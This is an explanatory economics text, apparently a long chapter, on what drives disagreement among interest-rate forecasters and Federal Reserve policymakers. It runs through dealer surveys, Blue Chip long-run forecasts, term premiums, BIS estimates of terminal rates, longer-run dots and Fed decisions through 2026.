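Core inflation leaves out food and energy prices. The coefficients α and β describe the reaction function, and a dealer who thinks the Federal Reserve will respond strongly to inflation has a high α. The economists estimated the coefficients from forecasts for three to twelve quarters ahead, pooling three surveys at a time so that the coefficients could change over the years. They then calculated two sets of hypothetical forecasts:

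- **Shared rule, own outlooks:** one α and one β for all dealers, combined with each dealer's own forecasts for inflation, unemployment and the long run.
- **Own rules, shared outlook:** a separate α and β for each dealer, combined with the panel's median forecasts for the economy.

If dealers disagreed mainly about the economy, the shared-rule forecasts should be about as far apart as the real ones. If they disagreed mainly about the Federal Reserve, the shared-outlook forecasts should be. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of forecasts for the end of 2024, in percentage points, was:

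| | January 2022 | December 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual forecasts | 1.0 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| Shared rule, own outlooks | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Own rules, shared outlook | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |

The gap between the shared-rule forecasts matches the actual gap in January and grows noticeably during the year. The shared-outlook forecasts are much too far apart from the start, and the gap between them hardly changes. The shared-rule forecasts are also much closer to dealers' actual forecasts in every survey. The economists conclude that differences in outlook account for "the lion's share of the increased disagreement".

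This may be too strong. The shared-rule gap grew by 0.6 points and the actual gap by 1.4, so different outlooks account for less than half of the widening. Measured by variance, the share is about a third, assuming the distribution keeps the same shape, so that variance is proportional to the square of the gap. Neither set of forecasts explains the rest.

Small samples explain much of the poor result for differing rules. Ten horizons and three surveys give at most 30 forecasts per dealer, and these contain much less information than 30 independent forecasts would, because a dealer's forecasts for neighbouring quarters are nearly the same. The shared rule, by contrast, is estimated from the whole panel. Errors in estimating the individual coefficients make dealers appear to disagree about the Federal Reserve even when they don't. If all dealers had the same α but the estimates of it varied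 with a standard deviation of 1.4, the errors alone would put the 90th and 10th percentiles about 3.5 points apart when inflation was one point above normal. The economists acknowledge that small samples are part of the reason for the wide gap, but point out that differing rules also fail to explain the increase during 2022. This second argument is better, since errors of a constant size would widen the gap equally at both dates.

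Larger samples would not solve another problem, which is that the two calculations do not divide the actual disagreement into two parts, and each can show disagreement where there is none. Suppose dealer A expects inflation one point above target and dealer B two points above, and both expect the policy rate to be two points above normal. Their rate forecasts are identical, but A's α is 2 and B's is 1. Given a shared outlook of 1.5 points, A's rule implies a rate 3.0 points above normal and B's 1.5, so they appear to disagree by 1.5 points. If they are instead given a shared rule, the best-fitting α is 1.2, which implies a rate 1.2 points above normal for A and 2.4 for B.

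The coefficients also describe how dealers' forecasts move together, not which forecasts influence the others, as the economists point out. For example, a dealer who expects very high interest rates will expect them to raise unemployment.

The shared-rule gap can also widen without any change in outlooks. If dealers' inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a shared α of 1.0 produces 0.4 points of disagreement about rates, and an α of 1.6 produces 0.64. This would be enough to raise the gap from 1.0 to 1.6. Forecasters do seem to have raised their estimates of α. The Banque de France economist Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, cites research by Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam which found that the response to inflation that forecasters attributed to the Federal Reserve rose significantly after it began raising rates in March 2022. Some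 of the disagreement attributed to different outlooks in the experiment may therefore come from a change in the shared reaction function.

### Asking dealers directly

A more direct way to test for different reaction functions is to ask every forecaster what policy rate they would expect under the same economic conditions. The New York Fed has occasionally done this. In its September 2024 *Survey of Primary Dealers* (New York Fed, 2024), it asked dealers what rate they would expect at the end of the year under nine hypothetical combinations of unemployment and core inflation for late 2024. In these combinations, each variable was half a percentage point above, equal to or half a percentage point below policymakers' latest median projection. The November 2022 survey (New York Fed, 2022), conducted near the height of the disagreement, included a similar question.

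If dealers agreed about the reaction function, their answers within each scenario should be almost identical. Vansteenberghe reports persistent disagreement of 26 to 96 basis points, equivalent to one to four ordinary rate moves. This is hard to reconcile with the New York Fed's finding that dealers agree on the reaction function.

But as Vansteenberghe notes, the scenarios give the level of inflation but not its cause. A dealer who imagines a temporary jump in oil prices will expect a milder response than one who imagines rising wages, even if both have the same view of the Federal Reserve. Dealers may also assume different growth or financial market conditions.

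Dealers' explanations support both accounts. In the December edition of the New York Fed's *Survey of Primary Dealers* (2022), several dealers said they had raised their rate forecasts because the economy or the labour market was stronger than they had thought, and several because inflation was persisting. Both reasons concern the outlook. Several others cited what Federal Reserve officials had said, which could have changed their view of the reaction function. Only 17 of the 25 dealers answered the question about output, inflation and unemployment, so the link between outlooks and rate forecasts may be based on about two thirds of the panel.

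### Why policymakers gave a different answer

The San Francisco Fed reached nearly the opposite conclusion about policymakers in the same month. It attributed only about a third of the variation in their disagreement over the dot plot to disagreement about the economy. Its index of dot plot disagreement rose above the pre-pandemic average in the first half of 2023. In the previous decade the index had fallen once rates began to rise, so the level of the policy rate can't be the main influence on how much policymakers disagree. Since 2020, disagreement about inflation had risen along with disagreement about rates, while disagreement about growth and unemployment had fallen.

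The difference between the panels may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Policymakers who dislike inflation to different degrees will choose different dots for the same economy, but dealers' own preferences should not affect their forecasts of what the committee will do.

The New York Fed's economists could match each dealer's outlook to the same dealer's rate forecast. The San Francisco Fed had only the published range of policymakers' economic projections, so its results probably understate the importance of the outlook.

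The most important difference may be in what the two studies measured. The New York Fed's economists looked at whether dealers with higher inflation forecasts also had higher rate forecasts at a given time. The San Francisco Fed's economists looked at whether disagreement about rates was high in the quarters when disagreement about the economy was high. Suppose that differences in inflation forecasts fully explain the differences between policymakers' dots, and that the inflation forecasts differ by the same amount every year. If the committee as a whole responds much more strongly to inflation in some years than in others, disagreement about rates will rise and fall while disagreement about inflation stays constant. The San Francisco economists would then attribute none of the variation over time to the outlook, while the New York economists would attribute all of the disagreement at any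 given time to it.

So both results can be right. To find out how much the panels matter, someone would have to run the New York Fed's experiment on the individual projections that the Federal Reserve releases after five years, and those from 2022 are still confidential.

A third study also arrives at a third, but of something else again. Dräger and Lamla (2015), in *Disagreement à la Taylor*, derived from the Taylor rule what disagreement about rates should look like if everyone uses the same rule:

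variance of rate forecasts = α² × variance of inflation forecasts + β² × variance of unemployment forecasts + 2αβ × covariance of the two

They tested this on 131 quarters of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, starting in late 1981, and measured disagreement by the interquartile range of forecasts one year ahead. When the range for inflation was one point wider, the range for the three-month Treasury bill rate was 0.85 points wider on average. Disagreement about unemployment had no statistically significant effect. Disagreement about inflation and unemployment together explained about a third of the variation in disagreement about the bill rate.

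Dräger and Lamla conclude that disagreement about inflation is the main driver of disagreement about interest rates, but two of their results count against this simple explanation. A central bank raises rates when inflation is high and cuts them when unemployment is high, so its response to inflation (α) is positive, its response to unemployment (β) is negative, and the covariance should have a negative coefficient. They found a significant positive coefficient and describe that sign as expected. Once they allowed for disagreement about the bill rate in the previous quarter, the model explained two thirds of the variation, but the effect of inflation disagreement shrank from 0.85 to 0.20 and was only marginally significant. Forecasters who disagreed about interest rates last quarter mostly still disagree this quarter, whatever has happened to their inflation forecasts.

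According to the BIS, disagreement about inflation one year ahead increased substantially in 2022, as did disagreement about interest rates. Disagreement about inflation then declined and stayed low, while disagreement about rates twelve months ahead remained high. Different inflation forecasts probably explain much of the wider dispersion of rate forecasts in 2022, but something else must have kept rate forecasts dispersed in 2023. Forecasters may have disagreed about the risk of a recession, how long the central bank would wait before cutting, or the level to which rates would eventually return.

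### Did rates simply have further to travel?

Dispersion might also have widened because the expected changes in rates were unusually large. If forecasters typically disagree by a fifth of the expected change, dispersion will be 0.2 points when they expect a change of one point and 0.8 when they expect four. The high dispersion of 2022 would then reflect the size of the expected changes more than any unusual confusion among forecasters. Research on the G7 had already found more disagreement when central banks were changing rates quickly.

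The forecasts for the end of 2024 allow a rough test. With the median projections of Federal Reserve policymakers as a stand-in for the distance that dealers expected, the figures for the start and end of 2022, in per cent and percentage points, are:

| | January 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate (midpoint) | 0.125 | 4.375 |
| Latest median projection for the end of 2024 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
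| Expected change by the end of 2024 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Distance from the median long-run rate (2.5%) | 2.4 below | 1.9 above |
| Gap between dealers' 90th and 10th percentiles | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The figures for December 2022 come from PCBB's *FOMC Update* (2022), a bank's summary of that month's decision. The expected change shrank from two points to almost zero, while the gap between forecasts more than doubled.

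The net change in December was small because the median projections showed the rate rising to 5.1% by the end of 2023 and then falling. Even added together, the rise and fall came to only about 1.7 points, less than the distance expected in January. Distance therefore can't account for the widening between these two dates. It may still matter at other times, and dealers may have had larger moves in mind than policymakers did.

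The kind of path that forecasters had to predict changed during the year. In January, they had to judge how far the Federal Reserve would raise rates from near zero. By December, a forecast for the end of 2024 depended on how high rates would peak, when the first cut would come and how fast rates would fall after that. Disagreements about each of these can add up even if the average forecaster expects the rate to end roughly where it began.

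Uncertainty may also depend on whether the rate is above or below its normal level, though the evidence here is only an analogy from euro area inflation. Vansteenberghe used density forecasts from the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1999 and 2026, and measured individual uncertainty as the average variance of forecasters' own distributions for inflation one year ahead. When the average forecast was at or below the ECB's 2% target, this variance stayed at about 0.38, however far below the target the forecast was. Above the target, it rose by about 0.86 for each percentage point of expected inflation. The typical forecaster's standard deviation was thus about 0.6 percentage points when expected inflation was 2% or less, and about 1.4 when it was 4%. Distance from the target accounted for 70% of the variation in individual uncertainty over time.

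Disagreement between the forecasters also rose steeply when expected inflation was above target. It rose slightly when expected inflation was below target too, although individual uncertainty did not change there.

Most of the evidence for the steep part comes from 2021 to 2023. In 2022 and 2023, many respondents also put a lot of probability on the survey's highest range, which has no upper limit, so the measured variance depends on the limit the analyst assumes. The estimated increase for those years is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

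In a companion paper, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (forthcoming), Vansteenberghe adjusts for how far expected inflation is from the target by dividing the width of each forecaster's distribution by the usual width at that distance. A forecaster who expects 4% inflation with a standard deviation of 1.4 points would then score about 1, as would one who expects 2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so neither would count as unusually uncertain.

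An analyst could adjust the dispersion of rate forecasts in the same way, but would first have to choose a rate to measure distance from, because no central bank announces a long-run target for its policy rate. The analyst could use today's rate or the long-run rate, but neither helps in the table above. The table does resemble the inflation results in that forecasts were closer together when the policy rate was below its long-run level than when it was above, though the lower bound is the more obvious reason for this.

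### Moving together and missing together

Dealers also revised their forecasts together in 2022. In the survey before the September meeting, they expected the policy rate to peak at 3.88%. In the October survey, they expected a peak of 4.875% (Derby, 2022). If every dealer had raised their forecast by the same amount, about one percentage point, dispersion would not have changed, even though a revision that large between consecutive surveys is a sign of considerable uncertainty.

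Dealers' forecasts became more accurate as the peak approached. In June 2023 they expected rates to peak at 5.38%, according to Derby, while the median policymaker projected 5.6%. The target range peaked the following month at 5.25% to 5.50%, with a midpoint of 5.375%.

The Federal Reserve then kept its rate unchanged until September 2024. By early that month, policymakers had made it clear that cuts were about to begin, but the size of the first one was still uncertain. Reuters (2024) polled 101 economists between 6 and 10 September. Of these, 92 expected a quarter-point cut and the other nine expected a half-point cut. On 18 September the Federal Reserve cut by half a point, to a range of 4.75% to 5.00% (Axios, *Federal Reserve delivers supersized half-point rate cut*, 2024).

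Economists had forecast a cut of 27 basis points on average, so the average error was 23 basis points. The dispersion of their forecasts was 7 basis points. The interquartile range was zero, and so was the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, because slightly fewer than one economist in ten had forecast the cut correctly. Economists had agreed about as closely in an earlier Wolters Kluwer poll, in which 86% of the 37 respondents expected a quarter-point cut and 14% a half-point cut, according to American Banker.

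These numbers understate how unsure economists were, because an economist who gives a half-point cut a 30% chance will still forecast a quarter-point cut. Reuters also asked how likely a half-point cut was at any of the year's three remaining meetings. Of the 71 who answered, 54 called it unlikely, including only five who said very unlikely.

Futures prices, which reflect probabilities, were a better guide. They briefly implied a chance of more than 50% of a 50-basis-point cut after a mixed jobs report on 6 September, but only about one in four by the time Reuters published its poll. Just before the decision the chance was 59%, according to investingLive's *Federal Reserve September interest rate decision* (2024). That implies an average expected cut of about 40 basis points, much closer to the actual 50 than the economists' 27.

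The comparison is a little unfair to the economists, because traders had another eight days to change their minds, and new inflation figures came out in that time. Christopher Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, said in an interview after the meeting that these figures had moved him towards a half-point cut, and that he would otherwise have thought a quarter point was a good idea. So, at least for him, the economists' forecast was right when they made it. The inflation figures were a common shock in the sense of the Lahiri–Sheng identity.

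Some economists may have updated their forecasts in time. Semafor's *US Fed cuts rates by half percentage point* (2024) reported that economists were shifting towards a half-point cut during September. But on the day of the decision, investingLive reported that economists still widely expected a quarter-point cut, so any shift was probably limited.

The economists had also relied on the same public statements. Waller and John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, had both spoken just before the poll, and neither had signalled support for a larger cut. At least one economist cited the two speeches as a reason to expect a quarter-point cut. After the decision, some of those polled complained that the Federal Reserve had not communicated clearly, according to a Reuters report by Ghosh. When forecasters all rely on the same officials' statements, their errors are not independent, and 92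 matching forecasts may contain little more information than a handful.

Before the September 2024 meeting, analysts agreed that rates would fall in both 2024 and 2025, but their forecasts for 2025 were much further apart. They expected total cuts of between 50 and 125 basis points in 2024 and between 25 and 175 in 2025, according to MNI's *Fed Preview* (2024).

Reuters polled economists again straight after the cut. Of 107 respondents, 86 expected another half point of cuts by the end of the year, 16 expected three quarters of a point and five expected a quarter. Dispersion was about 11 basis points, slightly more than before the September meeting. This time the majority was right, as the Federal Reserve cut by a quarter point in both November and December.

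## Disagreement about where interest rates will settle

Traders usually use "terminal rate" to mean the level at which the current run of rises or cuts will stop. Some economists use it for the long-run rate, the level they expect once inflation is at target and the economy is at its normal level. The two can be far apart. In December 2022, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projections showed the policy rate reaching 5.1% and eventually returning to 2.5%. The long-run rate matters much more than the peak to a pension fund buying thirty-year bonds.

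Forecasts for one year ahead contain little information about the long-run rate. Suppose a central bank closes a tenth of the distance between its current rate and the long-run rate every quarter. The forecast for h quarters ahead is then

forecast = 0.9ʰ × today's rate + (1 − 0.9ʰ) × long-run rate

Forecasters all know today's rate, so they can differ only in the second term. Four quarters ahead, 1 − 0.9⁴ is 0.34, so their forecasts reflect only about a third of their disagreement about the long-run rate. Five years ahead, their forecasts reflect almost nine tenths of it.

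Other disagreements also account for most of the dispersion at twelve months. In Cukierman and Lustenberger's data, US forecasts at that horizon had an average dispersion of 0.40 percentage points. If forecasters' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, as Federal Reserve policymakers' did in June 2025, they contribute 0.34 × 0.42 = 0.14 points, or about 13% of the variance. If disagreement about the long run doubled, twelve-month dispersion would rise only from 0.40 to 0.47, assuming that long-run views are unrelated to the other reasons for disagreeing. A change in the panel's membership could easily cause a rise of that size.

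### Agreement about the next quarter, disagreement about the next decade

Surveys that ask about the distant future avoid this problem. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) studies forecasts of the federal funds rate, economic growth and inflation from the Blue Chip survey of about 50 institutions between March 1986 and July 2013. The forecasts cover nine horizons, from the next quarter to a five-year average starting six or seven years ahead.

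Blue Chip publishes only averages for its long-range questions, so the gap between the top-ten and bottom-ten averages serves as the measure of disagreement. At short horizons, where individual answers are available, this gap is almost perfectly correlated with the standard deviation. If 50 forecasts follow a bell curve, the gap is about 2.8 times the standard deviation. With 40 forecasts it would be about 2.5 times, because the top and bottom ten would include forecasts closer to the middle.

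Forecasters disagreed at all nine horizons. Andrade and colleagues call the disagreement at the longest horizon fundamental disagreement, because it probably reflects different views of things that change slowly, such as the economy's potential growth rate. How disagreement changed with the horizon depended on the variable:

| | Next quarter | Six to eleven years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | little disagreement | wide disagreement |
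| Inflation | similar to the long run on average, but wider since about 2000 | similar to the next quarter on average |
| Economic growth | wide disagreement | less disagreement |

*Fundamental disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, reports the same three patterns. The lower bound on interest rates cannot be the main reason for the first pattern, because forecasters disagreed more about the long-run policy rate than about the next quarter's rate throughout the period, including the two decades before rates reached zero.

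The growth result does not necessarily contradict Patton and Timmermann, who found more disagreement at longer horizons, because their forecasts were for a fixed calendar year, and by November most of that year's growth has already happened. Blue Chip's respondents forecast every horizon on the same date, with the same information. Part of the decline may also come from how Blue Chip defines growth. Its near-term forecasts are for single quarters at an annual rate, which turns a difference of a quarter of a percentage point into a full point, while its longest forecasts are five-year averages. Averaging should narrow the range of long-run interest rate forecasts too, so their wide dispersion is more striking.

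Long-run forecasts are hard to check against outcomes. Nobody observes the long-run rate itself. Blue Chip's forecasts of five-year averages can eventually be compared with actual rates, but those made between 1986 and 2013 cover only about six separate five-year periods, too few to test whether forecasters made larger errors when they disagreed more.

### How gradual policy creates the pattern

Everybody can look up today's policy rate, so it may seem odd that forecasters disagree so much about its future. Liberty Street Economics' *What Drives Forecaster Disagreement about Monetary Policy?* (2016), a New York Fed blog post by Richard Crump and Stefano Eusepi, explains this with a rule in which the Federal Reserve moves gradually. One way to write such a rule is

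policy rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ) × (long-run rate + α × inflation gap + β × growth gap)

The inflation gap is the difference between inflation and its target, and the growth gap is the difference between growth and its sustainable pace. The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly the central bank changes interest rates.

Suppose forecaster A expects a long-run rate one percentage point higher than forecaster B does. A also expects a stronger economy, which adds another point to the rate in brackets next quarter. This second difference shrinks by a fifth each quarter as the economy returns to normal. The gap between their policy rate forecasts, in percentage points, depends on ρ:

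| Gap between A and B after | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradualism (ρ = 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Strong gradualism (ρ = 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

If the central bank responds at once, A and B disagree most about next quarter's rate, because they differ about both the economy and the long-run rate. If it moves gradually, both must forecast a rate close to today's for the next quarter, and their forecasts diverge only later. After five years, ρ hardly affects their disagreement, because the economy has returned to normal and they differ only about the long-run rate.

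Crump and Eusepi found the same contrast using the Blue Chip forecasts. A gradual rule reproduced the observed disagreement about the policy rate very well, including forecasters' close agreement at one and two quarters and their wide disagreement in the long run. Without the gradual adjustment, disagreement declined with the horizon.

Low dispersion at three months is therefore poor evidence that forecasters agree about monetary policy. In the example, A and B differ by two points about the rate the economy will need next quarter, yet their forecasts are only 0.20 points apart.

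### Growth matters more than inflation

Crump and Eusepi then asked why forecasters disagreed about the long-run policy rate. That rate depends on long-run inflation, the economy's long-run growth rate and how much people want to save, at home and abroad. Faster growth tends to raise it, because firms want to invest more and households that expect higher incomes save less.

Crump and Eusepi recalculated the disagreement that their rule implied under different assumptions. When all forecasters shared the same long-run rate, the implied disagreement was well below the actual level. Letting forecasters disagree about long-run inflation narrowed the gap only slightly, but adding disagreement about long-run growth nearly closed it. Crump and Eusepi conclude that doubts about the Federal Reserve's commitment to stable prices were not the main source of disagreement.

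Inflation was added first, so the order of the steps is unlikely to explain why it mattered so little. If two unrelated sources of disagreement each have a standard deviation of 0.30 points, the first one added raises dispersion from 0 to 0.30 and the second only from 0.30 to 0.42. Adding growth second could have increased its measured contribution if forecasters who expected high growth also tended to expect high inflation, since the second step would then include the effect of that overlap. A bigger limitation is that Blue Chip lacks individual long-range answers, so the calculation has to rely on a model of how forecasters' views fit together.

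It is also unclear why forecasters disagree about long-run growth. Patton and Timmermann attributed disagreement at long horizons to different prior beliefs. Andrade and colleagues showed that forecasters can disagree about the long run even if they all use the same model of the economy. In one version of their model, each forecaster sees slightly different, noisy data and has to judge whether a change is temporary or permanent. After two strong quarters, one forecaster may conclude that the economy's growth rate has risen permanently, while another thinks the increase is temporary. In a second version, forecasters update their information only occasionally, so some work with older data than others.

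Both versions reproduce the average pattern across horizons but not how much disagreement about the medium and long term varies over time, so something else must explain at least part of that variation. Beliefs that differ from the start may still be part of the explanation, since Ahn and Farmer find that, for inflation, long-term beliefs drive disagreement at long horizons in normal times.

### What long-run disagreement does to bond prices

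In *Fundamental Disagreement about Monetary Policy and the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, Cao, Crump and colleagues (2020) used the individual long-range forecasts that Andrade and colleagues lacked. These came from a sister survey, Blue Chip Economic Indicators, and covered the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1999 to 2016. Forecasts of the rate only two years ahead sometimes differed by as much as six percentage points, especially just after the Federal Reserve began large-scale bond purchases in 2009. Disagreement about the long-run rate varied less with the business cycle. At the end of the sample, some forecasters expected a long-run bill rate below 2% and others expected about 4%.

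To test whether forecasters answer at random for distant years, Cao and colleagues ranked them at each horizon and compared the rankings for neighbouring horizons. The correlation was around 0.7 at medium horizons and almost 0.9 at the longest, so those who expected high rates in six years also expected them in seven to eleven. The answers were therefore not random, but they may not have been carefully considered, because respondents who each copied one number across the form would also produce a high correlation.

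Investors who disagree about future short-term rates also disagree about the value of bonds. The term premium is the yield on a bond minus the average short-term rate expected over its life, which is the extra return for holding the bond instead of repeatedly buying bills. If the ten-year yield is 4.0%, an investor who expects short-term rates to average 2.5% sees a premium of 1.5 percentage points and will want to buy the bond, while one who expects 4.5% sees a premium of −0.5 percentage points and will prefer bills.

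Cao and colleagues found that the term premium implied by the average forecast rose and fell with disagreement about short-term rates, as did a standard estimate of the premium that uses no survey data. The link is plausible, but at long horizons both disagreement and the standard estimate fell between the mid-1980s and 2015, so they would be correlated even if they fell for different reasons.

Cao and colleagues also built a model of two investors who disagree about the long-run rate, and fitted it to bond yields and Blue Chip forecasts from 1983 to 2015. One investor's forecast is the average of the ten highest respondents' forecasts, and the other's is the average of the ten lowest. The gap between their ten-year-ahead forecasts shrank from more than four percentage points in the mid-1980s to about one by the end of the period, equivalent to a fall in the standard deviation from roughly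 1.5 to 0.4. The investor with the low forecasts expected an average premium of about two percentage points on ten-year bonds and bought them. As interest rates fell over three decades, bond prices rose and this investor became much richer than the other. Cao and colleagues estimate that this investor's weight in setting bond prices grew from 20% to just over 90%.

Weighted by wealth, the two investors' expected ten-year premiums averaged between about 0% and 2%, with no trend. The usual estimates, which treat the market as a single investor, show a long decline. The two investors are hypothetical, and the ten respondents with the lowest forecasts may be different firms in each survey. The result also depends on three decades of falling rates, and in 2022 an investor who expected higher rates would have done better. But the argument applies to any measure of dispersion. The standard deviation,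 for example, counts every forecaster equally, even though bond prices depend more on the investors with the most money.

Like dealers' forecasts of the peak in 2022, long-run forecasts can all change together without affecting dispersion. The whole range of forecasts in the individual data drifted down between 1999 and 2016. The range of policymakers' longer-run projections also moved down, with its midpoint falling from 3.80% in June 2015 to 3.15% in September 2016, according to FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate* (2026), a table in the St. Louis Fed's database.

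### Working out long-run rates from short-run forecasts

Most surveys do not ask professional forecasters for a long-run policy rate, so the BIS's *Growing uncertainty about terminal rates* (2024), which uses "terminal rate" for the long-run rate, inferred it from their other answers. The BIS took each forecaster's short-run interest rate forecast and removed the part due to that forecaster's expectations for inflation and output. In simplified form,

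inferred long-run rate = forecast policy rate − α × inflation gap − β × output gap

where the output gap is the distance between output and its normal level. By this measure, forecasters' disagreement about the long-run rate rose in 2021 and 2022 along with inflation, then declined somewhat. From mid-2024 it rose again in the euro area, the United Kingdom and the United States, although inflation was well on the way to its target. The BIS attributes the renewed rise partly to surprise at how well economies had withstood high interest rates, which suggested that the long-run rate might be higher than forecasters had thought.

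The result depends on the rule that the analyst assumes. Suppose forecaster A expects a policy rate of 4.5% and inflation of 3%, and B expects 3.5% and 2%. The target is 2% and both expect normal output:

| Assumed response to inflation (α) | A's inferred long-run rate (%) | B's inferred long-run rate (%) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

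The same four forecasts are consistent with A expecting a higher long-run rate than B, a lower one, or the same one. The BIS left the details of its rule to a working paper that had not yet been published.

Changes in measured disagreement are more reliable than its level if the errors from the rule stay constant, but in 2021 and 2022 they probably did not. If two forecasters agree about the long-run rate, but one thinks α is 1.0 and the other 1.5, their policy rate forecasts differ by two points when inflation is four points above target. An analyst who applies the same α to both will attribute the whole difference to disagreement about the long-run rate. Once inflation is only half a point above target, this error shrinks to 0.25 points. Different views of the reaction function could therefore have produced both the rise in measured disagreement and its later decline.

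By mid-2024 inflation was too close to target for this to matter much. The risk then was mistaking disagreement about the pace of cuts for disagreement about the long-run rate. With the US policy rate at 5.375%, a forecaster who expected cuts of 25 basis points a quarter would have predicted 4.375% in a year, and one who expected cuts of 50 would have predicted 3.375%. If both expected inflation at target and normal output, the formula would imply long-run rates a percentage point apart, even if both forecasters expected the rate to settle at 3%.

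Adding gradualism to the rule would reduce this problem but magnify small errors in the forecasts. If a twelve-month forecast reflects only a third of the long-run rate, the analyst has to multiply differences between forecasts by about three to recover the disagreement about that rate. A 0.1-point difference from rounding would then appear as a 0.3-point disagreement.

The BIS also found that the short-term rate implied by bond prices for five years ahead rose steadily in the months before December 2024. This is consistent with a higher long-run rate, but the BIS notes that such rates also contain term premiums. If premiums rise with disagreement, as Cao and colleagues found, some of the increase may reflect more disagreement among investors rather than a higher average forecast.

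### The longer-run dots

Policymakers' estimates of the long-run rate are the best support for the BIS's conclusion because they are stated directly. According to the BIS, most of these estimates, the longer-run dots, were still clustered around 2.5% at the end of 2023, as they had been two years earlier. By September 2024 the dots covered a substantially wider range.

They had not come back together by June 2025, as the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) shows. It defines the longer-run projection as the rate to which policy would converge with no further shocks to the economy. The 19 policymakers gave ten different answers:

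| Longer-run rate (%) | 2.5 | 2.625 | 2.875 | 3.0 | 3.125 | 3.375 | 3.5 | 3.625 | 3.75 | 3.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The earlier consensus of 2.5% had become the lowest answer, and only two policymakers still gave it. Dispersion grew with the horizon, much as it did among the Blue Chip forecasters:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Longer run |
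|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (%) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Dispersion (percentage points) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Inflation played no part in the disagreement about the longer run, because all 19 policymakers projected long-run inflation of 2.0%. Their projections for long-run growth had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Even if every extra point of growth raised the long-run rate by a full point, growth would account for only about a quarter of the variance in their longer-run rate projections. Most of the disagreement must have come from something else, such as different views of how much people want to save or how resilient the economy is to high rates. This suggests that Crump and Eusepi's result may not hold today, though it does not refute them, because they studied private forecasters in an earlier period.

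The median later rose from 3.0% to 3.1% in March 2026, according to the research firm Continuum Economics in *FOMC*. The firm took this as a sign that policymakers who think investment in AI lowers the long-run rate are in the minority. The evidence is thin, because two policymakers raising their dots would have moved the median that far on the June 2025 count. The median reached 3.2% in September 2026, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *美联储点阵图*.

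A rising median does not show whether the dots have moved closer together or further apart. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) reports that Warsh submitted no projections that month, which makes it slightly harder to compare dispersion with earlier years. The effect of one missing dot is small, because removing any single policymaker from the June 2025 count would leave a standard deviation between 0.39 and 0.43 points.

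Investors in September 2026 also agreed more about near-term policy than about policy further ahead. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), they thought a quarter-point rise at that month's meeting very likely, but considerable uncertainty remained about policy at longer horizons.

Disagreement about the long-run rate matters more for current decisions when the policy rate is close to policymakers' estimates of it. In June 2025 the midpoint of the target range was 4.375%, above all 19 longer-run dots. Policymakers therefore agreed that rates would eventually fall and disagreed only about how far, with estimates from half a point to nearly two points. By July 2026 the midpoint was 3.625%, within the range of the June 2025 dots. If policymakers' views had not changed, 15 of the 19 would have considered that rate high enough to slow the economy,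 two would have considered it neutral, and two would have considered it low enough to stimulate the economy.

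## The Federal Reserve in 2026: from disagreement about direction to disagreement about the end point

In December 2025, the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate for the third meeting in a row, to 3.50% to 3.75%. In mid-March 2026, more than two weeks into the US-Israeli war on Iran, the median policymaker still projected one more cut that year and none projected a rise. But Iran had shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and OPB's *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged* (2026) reports that by June US inflation was at its highest in three years. Kevin Warsh became chairman on 22 May. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged until September, raised it by a quarter point to 3.75% to 4.00%, and held it there in October. By early December, every economist in the Reuters poll expected another quarter-point rise on 9 December.

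### June: three cuts or a rise?

*As oil roundtrips, AI booms, and U.S. consumers spend* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg on the day of the June decision, described how far apart economists were on interest rates. Chris Hodge of the bank Natixis expected two quarter-point cuts because prices were rising faster than wages and he thought consumers would soon spend less. He also doubted that the Federal Reserve would want to raise rates in response to inflation caused by supply problems. Citi expected three cuts, in September, October and December. Oil had fallen below $80 a barrel after the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the strait. Other economists thought inflation, investment and hiring were strong enough to force the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

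Citi's forecast implied a year-end policy rate of 2.875%, measured at the midpoint of the target range. The highest dot in that day's projections was 4.375%, 1.5 percentage points higher.

The usual summary statistics did not show such a gap. The New York Fed had surveyed 61 firms in early June, and for every meeting up to January 2027, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the rates they considered most likely were all 3.63%, or no change. Yet the same firms were unsure even about the direction of rates. On average, they gave only a 43% chance to no change by the end of 2026, 30% to a higher rate and 26% to a lower one.

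Four measures from June, all for the policy rate at the end of 2026, give very different impressions:

| Measure | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Interquartile range of the firms' most likely rates | 0 |
| Standard deviation of policymakers' dots | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation of the firms' averaged probabilities | 0.36 |
| Typical error of past forecasts made in summer | 0.7 |

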